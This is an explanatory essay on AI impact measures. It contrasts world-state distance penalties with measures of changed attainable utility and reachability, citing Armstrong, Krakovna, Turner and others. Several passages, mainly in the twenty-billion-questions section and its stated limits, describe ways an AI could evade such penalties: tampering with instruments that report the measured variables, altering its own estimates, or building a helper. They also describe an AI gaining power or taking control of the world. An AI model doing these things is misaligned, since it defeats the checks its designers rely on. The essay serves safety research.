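# Why world-state difference fails as a definition of AI impact

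## What an impact measure is and what it compares

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an AI system's action disturbs the world. Designers subtract that number from the system's reward, so that an action with large effects is worth taking only if it helps the task a great deal. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s to guard against accidents that nobody had thought to forbid. "Disturbs" is hard to define. The obvious definition measures the difference between the state of the world after the action and some reference state. Critics of that definition, including Alex Turner, argue that it counts changes nobody cares about and that its results depend on how one describes the world. They would rather measure changes in what an agent can achieve, which Turner calls attainable utility.

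The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even without a malfunction. The reward contains no term for vases, so breaking one doesn't reduce it, and saving a second is enough reason for the robot to do so. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can find and penalise every such disruption in advance.

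The list of harms also grows as the machine becomes more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to filter spam from an email account. A weak system will sort the messages, but a very powerful one could satisfy the same goal by shutting down the internet. Designers can add safety clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't reduce people's happiness or free will), but they need more clauses each time the system becomes able to affect more things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital encyclopedia article *Low impact* adds that such a list is a blacklist, which is vulnerable when the system gains the ability to affect something new.

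Researchers therefore want a general penalty on disturbance. Such a penalty might work because very different jobs can have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Disturbances are also more likely to do harm than good, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers usually specify the task part fairly well, and a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the environment part. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described the aim on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", in which the agent may not do exactly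 what people want but should at least avoid catastrophes.

### The penalised objective

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns from a numerical score. At each moment the agent's environment is in some *state*. The agent chooses an *action*, such as stepping left or lifting a box, the environment enters a new state, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

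Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a penalty to the score. Leaving out the time indices, the agent receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

The first term is the ordinary task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. In the penalty, *s* is instead the state the agent has actually brought about one step later. The *baseline* *s*′ is the state it is compared with. The *deviation measure* *d* turns these two states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task reward.

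Invented figures can illustrate the effect of β. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for crossing the room and loses 0.02 points in time if it walks round the vase, and *d* is 0.1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it stays intact. When β is 1, breaking the vase saves 0.02 points but incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the agent walks round it. When β is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01, so the agent breaks the vase. Now suppose the agent instead earns 1 point for making an omelette, and *d* is 0.3 for the broken eggs. When β is 1, the agent still makes the omelette, for a net 0.7 points. When β is 5, the penalty is 1.5, so the agent does better to leave the eggs alone. The agent both spares the vase and makes the omelette only if β is between 0.2 and about 3.3.

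Krakovna and colleagues use the vase and the omelette to make the same point, and they explain why they prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition. Breaking the vase and making the omelette are both irreversible. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however much the cook wanted one. With a penalty, the agent can still make a change the task needs if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

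Notation for the objective varies. Armstrong and Levinstein write it as *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the task, *R* the penalty and μ the weight. They give *u* an upper limit but not *R*, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues call the weight λ and note that the general form covers most proposals in the literature.

Choosing the baseline is a separate problem. The simplest choice is the starting state, but then the agent has reason to stop people from changing anything, for instance by taking away food that someone is about to eat. Armstrong and Levinstein compare instead with the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. This removes the motive to interfere but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt just before the vase falls and breaks may afterwards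 put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A third option, stepwise inaction, compares with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each effect and gains nothing by undoing its work. But doing nothing can also cause harm, as Lindner and colleagues point out with the example of an agent driving a car on a highway.

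The dispute over world-state difference is about the deviation measure *d*, and it remains whichever of these baselines is used. Krakovna and colleagues separated the choice of baseline from the choice of *d* because they lead to different kinds of failure. A bad baseline causes an agent to interfere with other people or undo its own work. A bad deviation measure can fail to penalize further damage. For example, if *d* depends only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, it reaches its maximum as soon as one vase is broken. The agent then gets no additional penalty for breaking a hundred, and changing the baseline does not fix this.

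### One kitchen, three descriptions

To compute a distance between two states, we first have to decide what a state is. The *world state* of a kitchen is everything true of it at a given moment, down to the finest physical detail. It includes the vase on the table, the kettle cooling on the stove, the window ajar and the woman reading a newspaper. Every program works instead on a *state representation*, a description that somebody chose or that the program learned.

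Three different descriptions of the kitchen can all be true at once. A physicist might give the position and velocity of each particle. A visitor would list what is in the room and where: a table, a vase, a kettle, a window, and a woman with her newspaper. A household robot might store a few variables recording that the vase is intact, the window is open, the kettle is at 60 degrees, and one person is present.

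If the robot walks past the table without touching anything, almost everything changes in the particle description, because the robot pushes air, which pushes more air. In the list of objects, only the robot has moved. The table of variables doesn't change. If the robot breaks the vase, one entry in the table of variables changes from "intact" to "broken", the list of objects loses a vase and gains a few dozen shards, and the particle description has one more rearrangement among many. A deviation measure can only compare descriptions, so each of the three gives it a different pair of inputs for what people would call one event.

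The table of variables is an example of *coarse-graining*, which means treating many detailed states as one because they agree on chosen variables. In Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, two possible worlds *v* and *w* are equivalent if and only if *V*<sub>v</sub> = *V*<sub>w</sub>, where *V*<sub>w</sub> is the list of values that the chosen variables take in *w*. This sorts all possible worlds into cells, and a change within a cell counts as no change. If the table records the kettle's temperature in steps of ten degrees, two worlds that differ only in whether the kettle is at 61 or 62 degrees belong to the same cell.

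Some coarse-graining seems unavoidable when comparing states. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that everything an agent does or fails to do changes how particles are arranged, and that the difference grows with time, so a penalty on fine physical detail may be much the same for every action. But a coarse description can hide differences that matter. If it omits the gas tap, it treats a safe kitchen and a kitchen filling with gas as the same state. Designers may also lose control of how coarse the description is. Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system might predict the consequences of its actions better if it could change its own features, and then nobody outside the system would be setting how fine those features are.

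The particle description and the list of objects differ in more than level of detail. They have different *ontologies*, meaning that they divide the world into different kinds of thing. An entry for whether the vase is intact makes sense only in a description that has vases in it. In an example from Arbital, the designers define impact as the total movement of atoms, and the system later adopts a physics that has quarks but no atoms. The penalty would then be zero for every action, even though only the system's model of the world had changed. Arbital calls for a distance that would work whether the system models its surroundings as atoms, quarks, quantum fields, small cubes of space or the equivalent of chess moves, and says that this already sounds far from trivial.

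### What a definition has to do

A definition of impact meant for use in a penalty should rank acts roughly as people do. Breaking a vase should rank above walking round it, and flooding the house well above either. The size of the gaps also matters, because β can only trade impact against reward if harmless acts score much lower than harmful ones. The match need only be rough because people's own judgements are unclear in some cases. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They hold that the breakfast should not count as high impact, since many small things could have swung so close a vote. Plenty of people would hesitate over that verdict, so it seems unfair to reject a definition over this case,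 though it is fair to reject one over the vase.

The definition also has to work without a full account of human values. Designers who had such an account could write it straight into the reward and would have little use for an impact measure. Those who lack one want a safeguard that does not fail in the same places as their best guess at what people want. In 2018 Turner drew up a list of desiderata for impact measures, and this demand appears there as "value-agnostic", in a stricter form: the measure should be objective and need no information about human goals at all. (He has since stopped endorsing that way of grading measures.)

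Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, perhaps nobody minds, but if it is some special kind, the spill matters, and only what people want distinguishes the two cases. She doesn't think it is very important for a measure to be strictly value-agnostic, since designers could include some information about preferences in the state representation or in the weights on different outcomes. She is less sure that building such a measure would be easier than learning human values outright. Her example counts against requiring a measure to use no information about values, but not against the fairer requirement that it be easier to build than a full model of them.

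Finally, the measured impact should not depend on an arbitrary choice of description, a property Turner lists as "representation-agnostic". If a robot breaks a vase and the impact goes from small to large only because somebody reorganised the table of variables, the number reflects the table more than the act. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, describes two early proposals based on state distance as likely to be sensitive to the choice of variables and distance metric.

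No measure can give the same result under every description, because it can't detect a broken vase from a description that leaves vases out. Anyone who claims that a measure is *representation-invariant* therefore has to state the class of descriptions over which its result stays the same. Recording the kettle's temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius should certainly make no difference, but it is much harder to say whether describing particles instead of objects should make any.

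A designer can easily meet one of these demands at the expense of another. Putting vases, people and gas taps into the table and leaving out the air molecules can get the ranking right. But, as Arbital argues, which variables are important enough to protect is itself a complicated question about values.

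## The case for measuring change in the state of the world

People who favour state distance reply that if a measure covers enough of the world, nobody has to decide which parts are important. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky models the universe as a set of variables. An agent that changes few variables of any kind should leave most of the important ones alone, even if nobody can say which those are. An agent told to paint every car pink should avoid paint full of tiny machines that keep copying themselves afterwards, even if nobody thought to forbid them. Yudkowsky hopes that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, unlike a list of bad effects, and that an AI could learn it from a manageable amount of training.

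The size of a change also looks like a fact about the world, on which people with opposed goals can agree. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, the cautious approach is to count an act as impactful if anyone considers it so, because overestimating impact makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous.

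A measure of this kind might also catch harms that nobody foresaw. Naiff and Goel point out that few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would have knock-on effects on many things they do care about. A penalty on changes to the moon would therefore discourage some disasters that no designer had written down. (Naiff and Goel don't think a measure can ignore values completely, since somebody still has to say roughly what is relevant to people.)

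### Twenty billion questions

The best-known proposal of this kind is what Armstrong and Levinstein call "twenty billion questions". It goes back to Stuart Armstrong's 2012 forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which put the number at twenty million. Armstrong reasoned that once a superintelligent AI is at large, its goal is the most important fact anyone can know about the future. For example, who becomes the next US president hardly matters if an AI is about to fill the universe with smiley faces. Conversely, a world with a low-impact AI should look much like a world without it.

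To compare those two worlds, the designers need some chance that the AI never runs. In the 2012 post, a "master" AI writes the source code for a "disciple" AI, which will make up to a thousand paper clips in a factory. A random event has a small chance of erasing the code as it travels down a wire. Armstrong and Levinstein also use a wire, but only one AI. The signal that switches on the AI passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. They write *X* for the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* for when it doesn't.

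Comparing the possible futures one by one doesn't work. A fully described world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero given ¬*X* or zero given *X*, however harmless the AI is. The designers therefore coarse-grain, describing worlds by an enormous number of variables that are as broad and diverse as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. (The 2012 list included the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses.) The designers sort continuous quantities into bins and leave out anything tied too directly to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too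 small to notice.

The AI estimates how probable each list of values *V*<sub>w</sub> is if it is switched on and if it is not, and the penalty is the largest gap between the two:

*R* = max<sub>w</sub> |*P*(*V*<sub>w</sub> | *X*) − *P*(*V*<sub>w</sub> | ¬*X*)|

In an invented example with a single variable, the Shanghai index has a 0.3 chance of falling, 0.4 of staying level and 0.3 of rising without the AI. If the AI only filters spam, the chances might be 0.3, 0.41 and 0.29, so *R* is 0.01. If the AI takes over the market and forces the index up, the chances become 0, 0 and 1. The largest gap is then in the chance of a rise, so *R* is 0.7.

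Taking the maximum works less well with many variables. Suppose the AI moves the world from a million equally likely cells to a different million. No cell's probability has changed by more than a millionth, so *R* is a millionth, even though the outcome is certain to fall in a cell that was impossible before. The 2012 post instead adds up the gaps over all the cells, which here gives 2, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein say "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, so the general idea doesn't depend on this formula.

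Because *R* compares probabilities, it mostly ignores consequences that the AI can't predict. Suppose switching on the AI will change where a hurricane strikes, but nobody can predict the new location. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong has the AI estimate the probability of each outcome with and without the disciple running, then take the difference. A hurricane in any given place is about as likely either way, so the difference is close to zero. If the AI instead estimated directly how much the two worlds will differ, it would get a large number, because it can predict that a hurricane will move. Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong thanks for his help, defended this reasoning in the comments. He wrote that what he does now doesn't significantly affect the odds of a coin flip tomorrow, even if he is omniscient. The same reasoning is supposed to apply when a breakfast swings a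 close election.

Anyone who writes human values directly into a goal has to define terms like "person" and "happiness" correctly, because the AI will act on the definition it gets. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that their variables need much less care. They would define the Shanghai closing figure as the output along one particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry nothing, or noise. This shouldn't matter, because the variable only has to help sort worlds into cells, and it can do that even when it doesn't mean "closing figure". No one has to measure billions of quantities either, since the AI works out *R* from its own best estimates.

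Armstrong and Levinstein also argue that each added variable makes evasion harder. Ten yes-or-no variables sort worlds into 1,024 cells, and thirty sort them into more than a billion. To change the world drastically and escape the penalty, an AI would have to satisfy the constraints on all the variables at once. They picture a box in a space with one dimension for every variable. The box contains the point where there is no AI, the AI has to keep the world inside it, and they hope that everything in the box is safe. To be confident of constraining a superintelligent AI, they would want millions of variables, if not billions.

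Armstrong's 2012 argument relied more on incentives. An AI that can gain at most a thousand paper clips has little reason to risk a large penalty for more ambitious plans. Yudkowsky objected in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the AI might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the AI. Christiano answered that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task is worth between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a penalty that is at least 1 for massive nanotechnology but smaller than the expected value of some useful plan. He thought they could manage this for an AI in a sealed box, with variables that cover only the outside world over the next hour. He was more doubtful about the generally useful version that Armstrong wanted.

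A penalty on all change also has to leave the AI able to do its job. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting its output. In *low impact versus low side effects*, Armstrong describes the aim as having no general impact "except in this specific way we allow". Suppose the AI sends a message *O*, and a separate system sends a random message whenever the AI is off. The designers then compare only worlds with the same message, using *P*(*V*<sub>w</sub> | *X*, *O*) and *P*(*V*<sub>w</sub> | ¬*X*, *O*) in the formula. The penalty no longer covers the effects of the message, but it still covers any influence the AI has by other routes. The message itself could still be very dangerous.

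Twenty billion questions has another advantage if the AI can build other AIs, because the measure is *non-indexical*, meaning that it doesn't refer to any particular agent. If the Shanghai exchange shuts down, the penalty is the same whether the AI shut it down or built a helper that did. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that building a helper therefore doesn't let the AI avoid the penalty, provided the baseline is the world in which the AI never acted. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI can avoid the penalty by building a helper and then doing nothing at every step. The actual state is then identical to the baseline state, and the helper can pursue the task without restriction.

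Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch two measures that don't require a list of variables. One compares the overall shapes of the two probability distributions (their means, variances, peaks and so on), since a powerful AI would probably narrow a wide spread of futures down to the few it wants. They admit that an AI might produce a distribution with an innocent shape in which those few futures still come about. The other measure is based on detectability. If no record remains of somebody who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. So they imagine an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of information about the world some decades after the AI may have run. The measure is the share of all the information that the reasoner needs before the odds reach more than ten to one on whether the AI was on, and the larger the share, the lower the impact. (A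 further proposal, which looks at effects on a large set of utility functions, is closer to the rival approach.)

### A distance within any model of the world

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky considers a distance that would apply to whatever variables the AI uses, which is meant to handle an AI that stops believing in atoms. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that possible universes and their physics can be described in a language where every description comes with an obvious distance between outcomes.

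Let *M* be any model of the world that the AI might adopt, and let *o* and *o*′ be two outcomes in *M* that its actions could produce. The distance ‖*o* − *o*′‖ obeys the usual rules: it is zero only between an outcome and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going by way of a third outcome never makes it shorter. The designers choose a policy π<sub>0</sub> that counts as doing nothing. The penalty for any other policy π<sub>k</sub> is proportional to

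𝔼[‖(*o* | π<sub>0</sub>) − (*o* | π<sub>k</sub>)‖]

which is the expected distance between the outcome of doing nothing and the outcome of π<sub>k</sub>. Unlike twenty billion questions, this takes account of how far things have moved. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula treats two cells as equally different whether they are neighbours or worlds apart, whereas here a kilometre counts for more than a centimetre. On the other hand, an expected distance doesn't cancel out unforeseeable effects in the way that a difference of probabilities does, so the hurricane that moves to an unknown place is a problem again. Yudkowsky himself lists chaotic systems such as the weather among the difficulties.

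If such a distance existed, it would behave sensibly at every level of detail. In a model made of quantum fields, it would measure how particles move, instead of reaching its maximum for every action. In a cruder model, it would measure changes in the cruder quantities. Developers could then observe the penalty in a weak system with a simple picture of the world before relying on it in a strong one. Yudkowsky doesn't construct the distance, and he presents the exercise partly to show how much is hidden in the phrase "minimum footprint". But he thinks that low impact may still have a much simpler core than "avoid bad impacts", and that it might be possible, though nerve-racking, to train an AI to make low-impact plans without finding the exact definition.

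He also suggests a less demanding use for an impact measure. It could sort the effects of a plan by size and alert human operators to all the large ones. After a cure for cancer, for example, the operators might approve of people feeling healthier and more people being alive, and tell the AI to minimise all other effects. The measure wouldn't have to distinguish good effects from bad ones, as long as it never missed a large one.

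### Penalising changes to objects

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing under the forum name TurnTrout, proposed a measure called *whitelisting*, which works on a list of objects. He was still trying to improve state-based measures, and had already rejected total particle displacement, partly because random events throughout the universe would dominate it and nothing in it relates to what happens on Earth.

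Turner's agent divides its surroundings into objects and estimates the probability that each one belongs to a given class. For example, it might give an object on a table a 95% chance of being a vase and a 5% chance of being debris. After the agent knocks it over, those figures might be 2% and 98%. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the probability that has moved from one class to another, in this case 0.93, unless the change from vase to debris is on a whitelist of permitted changes. It learns this whitelist from examples, such as videos of other agents making acceptable changes. Each permission applies in one direction only, so permission to turn dirty plates into clean ones doesn't allow the agent to dirty them again.

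Whitelisting is attractive because an incomplete whitelist does less damage than an incomplete list of harms. If designers leave a harmless change off the whitelist, the agent only misses an opportunity. A whitelist can also discourage some kinds of cheating. An agent that must find the shortest path of blue tiles may learn to paint the red tiles blue if it has a can of blue paint. Whitelisting would penalize it for doing so.

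Turner compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisting one in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and the reward didn't penalize breaking anything. The ordinary agent broke over 80 vases. The whitelisting agent completed every level without a side effect, as long as simulated sensor noise stayed at reasonable levels. This is good evidence that whitelisting works when the agent has a suitable set of object classes, but the simulation supplied those classes, so it doesn't test how a robot would acquire them.

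Turner explicitly assumed that the world divides into discrete objects, that the classes describe the vast majority of bad side effects at least indirectly, and that the classes stay the same as the agent learns. He also sketched a version without sharp classes, in which each object is a point in a space of learned features and the penalty depends on how far a change is from the nearest permitted one. Neither version would penalise an agent for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, because the drive is still a drive afterwards. He was fairly confident that whitelisting would help in the short and medium term, but sceptical that it would keep working for much more capable systems.

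### Distance penalties in reinforcement learning

Designers can fairly easily give a learning agent a penalty based on state distance. Naiff and Goel restate the "twenty billion questions" approach in this setting by choosing a set of *features*, each a function that turns a state into a number. Their deviation measure is the expected size of the largest difference between the features of the actual state and those of the baseline state. They note that designers could compare the two in other ways.

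*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tried a simple penalty based on the grid's distance from its initial configuration, in environments where agents create and remove patterns of cells. The penalty almost always reduced performance on the task, and no single penalty weight was clearly best. In levels where new yellow patterns kept appearing at random, it made the agent more destructive, because destroying them brought the grid closer to its starting state. A defender of state distance can fairly blame this on using the starting state as the baseline.

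Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, designed a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact. Write *d*<sub>t</sub> for the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at step *t*, and γ for the *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1 by which the agent multiplies its rewards once more for every step it has to wait. As Naiff and Goel present the method, the penalty at each step is

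γ*d*<sub>t+1</sub> − *d*<sub>t</sub>

so the agent pays when the distance grows and gets something back when it shrinks. Over a whole run, the discounted penalties add up to

(γ*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>) + γ(γ*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup>(γ*d*<sub>3</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Every distance except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The agent starts at the baseline, so *d*<sub>0</sub> is zero, and only γ<sup>T</sup>*d*<sub>T</sub> remains after *T* steps.

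Suppose a robot opens the front door to take in groceries and then shuts it. If the open door counts as a distance of 1, opening it adds a penalty of γ. Closing it reduces the penalty by 1, which is worth γ after discounting, so the total is zero. A penalty on the distance itself would have applied at every step the door stood open. By the same arithmetic, a robot that breaks a vase and replaces it with an identical one before the end has a total penalty of zero. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the owner felt about the vase.

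The penalty works with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without predicting the consequences of each action. Griffin and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, errors in the penalty leave the best policy unchanged, and they bound how much worse the policy can get otherwise. They tested the penalty only in grid worlds, where it prevented side effects and still let agents finish their tasks.

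### Limits that the proposers accepted

Armstrong and Levinstein write that they want "no important impact", and they never claimed that every difference between two worlds matters. It matters little if the atoms that make up the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but a great deal if the AI escapes and eliminates all humans. The long list of variables approximates importance without defining it. Armstrong had acknowledged in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the approximation can go wrong by grouping together worlds that people would find very different, or by separating worlds they would consider virtually identical.

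Armstrong and Levinstein also worried about how to set the weight μ. Designers could start with a very large μ, so that the AI does nothing, and reduce it until the AI does something useful. But a million small reductions might make no difference, and the next one might take the AI past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe range. The mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI development. The AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

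Another weakness is that the AI calculates *R* with its own probability estimates, and if it can modify itself, it might change how it makes those estimates. One could argue that a low-impact AI would make sure its later versions had low impact too, but Armstrong and Levinstein didn't find this fully reassuring.

Finally, they conceded that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it liked. Armstrong had made a similar point in 2012, writing that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos and leave every country's GDP much as it was, or, more plausibly, interfere with whatever instruments report GDP to it. The variables are therefore meant only to help stop the AI before it makes sweeping changes. An AI that isn't yet powerful enough to control the variables would have to gain that power first, and the penalty can stop it only if gaining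 power disturbs enough of them that the attempt isn't worthwhile.

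## The case for measuring change in what an agent can do

A thief who memorises the combination of a bank vault can now take the money, though almost nothing has changed except a few connections in the thief's brain. An AI could gain power in much the same way, by learning a password or copying a key, and a penalty on changed variables might stay close to zero. Some researchers therefore want to compare what an agent can do before and after an action. Three proposals move from comparing states to comparing abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein made the first in the same paper that proposed twenty billion questions.

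### Changes in expected utility

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the idea that news of an important event tells you more about the future than ordinary news does. If learning that somebody switched on the AI tells you no more about the things you care about than some random fact would, the AI has had little impact. To represent what people care about, they use *utility functions*, each of which gives every possible world a number for how well it satisfies some goal. They take a large set 𝒰 of these functions and define the penalty as

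*R* = max<sub>u∈𝒰, S⊂ℱ</sub> |𝔼(*u* | *S*, *X*) − 𝔼(*u* | *S*, ¬*X*)|

As before, *X* is the event that the AI is turned on. ℱ is a large set of facts that could be true whether or not *X* happens, and *S* is any selection of those facts. *R* is the largest gap between the expected value of *u* with the AI on and with it off, across all goals *u* and all selections *S*.

Suppose 𝒰 contains one function for people's health, one for their savings and one for the survival of the vase. If the AI breaks the vase, the expected value of the third function might fall from 0.9 to 0, so *R* is at least 0.9. If the AI only stirs the air, none of the expected values change and *R* is 0.

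Conditioning on the facts in *S* reveals effects that matter only in some circumstances. If a robot takes the only key to a medicine cabinet when nobody is likely to need medicine, expected health barely changes. But given that someone falls ill, expected health is much lower if the robot has the key, and *R* includes that difference. This is already close to measuring what people can do, although the formula doesn't represent an agent choosing between actions.

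Armstrong and Levinstein suggest filling the set 𝒰 by having the AI, or some other superintelligence, pick a class of functions that probably contains everything humans do or might care about. The designers would add a variety of others to guard against unforeseen weaknesses. They would also have to remove any function that depends directly on whether the AI is on. Otherwise a function worth 1 in every world with a running AI and 0 in every other world would make *R* equal to 1 whatever the AI did.

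Including every utility function with values between 0 and 1 would avoid the selection problem, but it would turn the proposal back into a measure of state difference. One of these functions is worth 1 in every world that the AI makes more likely and 0 in all the rest. For that function, the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is half of what Armstrong's 2012 formula gives when applied to fully described worlds. So any advantage the proposal has over twenty billion questions comes from the choice of goals.

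### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure what the agent itself can still bring about. They define the *reachability* of a state *y* from a state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max<sub>π</sub> 𝔼[γ<sub>r</sub><sup>N<sub>π</sub>(x;y)</sup>]

This *R* is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty. *N*<sub>π</sub>(*x*; *y*) is the number of steps the policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ<sub>r</sub> is a discount factor. If γ<sub>r</sub> is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state a hundred steps away has about 0.37. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ<sub>r</sub> is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and *R*(*x*; *y*) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from *x* to *y*.

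The simplest penalty based on reachability is *unreachability*, 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. It gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

The same flaw can lead an agent to choose the worse of two ordinary routes. In the Box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it right, to a position from which the agent can still move it. Even on the longer path, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, so the agent has no reason to take the longer one.

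*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent might want to get to, instead of only the baseline:

*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|𝒮|) · Σ<sub>y∈𝒮</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

Here 𝒮 is the set of all states and |𝒮| is the number of states. For each state *y*, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach *y* from the baseline state and from the current state. *d*<sub>RR</sub> is the average reduction in reachability across all states, counting any increase as zero. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box somewhere else unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. The agent therefore has a reason to take the longer path.

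Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With γ<sub>r</sub> equal to 1, breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so *d*<sub>RR</sub> is 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so *d*<sub>RR</sub> is 3/4.

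This improvement is smaller than it looks when the room holds a hundred vases. Breaking *k* vases cuts off a share of 1 − 2<sup>−k</sup> of all the states, because each broken vase halves the number of states that can still be reached. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten, and very nearly 1 for a hundred. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one, and almost all of the difference comes from the first few. The formula gives every state equal weight, but people don't value vases that way. Krakovna and colleagues mention that human feedback could supply better weights.

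Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalty counts each state the agent has lost, and gaining a new state doesn't offset the loss. An older measure, *empowerment*, measures an agent's control over its surroundings, roughly by how many different futures it can reliably bring about. (Formally, it is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state.) An agent that loses one possible future and gains another may be exactly as empowered as before. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment could therefore miss an agent that destroys something valuable while swapping one object for another.

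Still, relative reachability sums over the states in a representation, so somebody has to choose which states it contains. In a large environment the agent can hardly ever recreate a state exactly, and most states would be out of reach whatever it did. For this case, Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant in which reaching a state *z* earns partial credit *e*<sup>−δ(z,y)</sup> towards reaching *y*, where δ is the distance between the two states. The credit is 1 if the states are identical and about 0.37 if they are a distance of 1 apart. But the designers then need a measure of distance between states, which critics of state difference had hoped to avoid. Turner objected in 2018 that relative reachability needed both a sensible representation of the world and a perfect distance measure to work at scale.

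Reachability also leaves out every drawback of getting to a state except the time it takes. If the agent can get to a state in one step but only by doing something ruinous, the state still counts as easy to reach.

### Attainable utility as a theory of why things matter

In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) asks why events feel important to people and gives readers fifteen minutes to find the explanation common to several cases. A traffic jam matters a lot to a commuter who is late for work, but to almost nobody else. If the sun exploded, it would matter to nearly anyone on Earth, whatever they wanted from life, but not to an alien near another star. Expectations matter too. People who had grown up believing that the sun was about to explode would be overjoyed to learn that it wasn't, but everyone else already assumes this.

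Turner proposes that an event feels important to us when it changes our ability to get what we want. He calls this ability *attainable utility*, meaning how well someone could achieve a given goal from now on if they tried their best. It differs from how well they are already doing. Turner compares it to the additional dollars you could get within a year if you acted optimally, as opposed to the dollars you have now.

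On this view, the same event can have a different impact on each agent. If the ocean floods a forest, deer become much less able to survive there and fish become more able to. Turner separates events that matter only to agents with particular goals from events that matter to almost any agent, such as an asteroid hitting the planet. He doesn't need a separate account of why objects or states are worth preserving, because people want to keep a vase, or access to a room, for what it means to them. He considered the suggestion that impact might be our ability to reach different states, weighted by how much we care about each, and said it was a needlessly complicated version of his own theory.

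Turner's readers tried to find exceptions. One imagined a taxi driver who has no preference between destinations, and argued that a customer's address has a large impact on him because it determines everything he does next. Turner replied that the address doesn't change how well the driver can get what he wants, and that hearing it feels like learning a fact. Another reader proposed a distant alien planet where joy and suffering exactly cancel out and which nobody here could ever affect. The reader thought its destruction would still feel like a big deal. Turner said that, given those assumptions, it wouldn't feel that way to him. Their disagreement matters because the theory is about how people feel, though a case this contrived isn't strong evidence against it.

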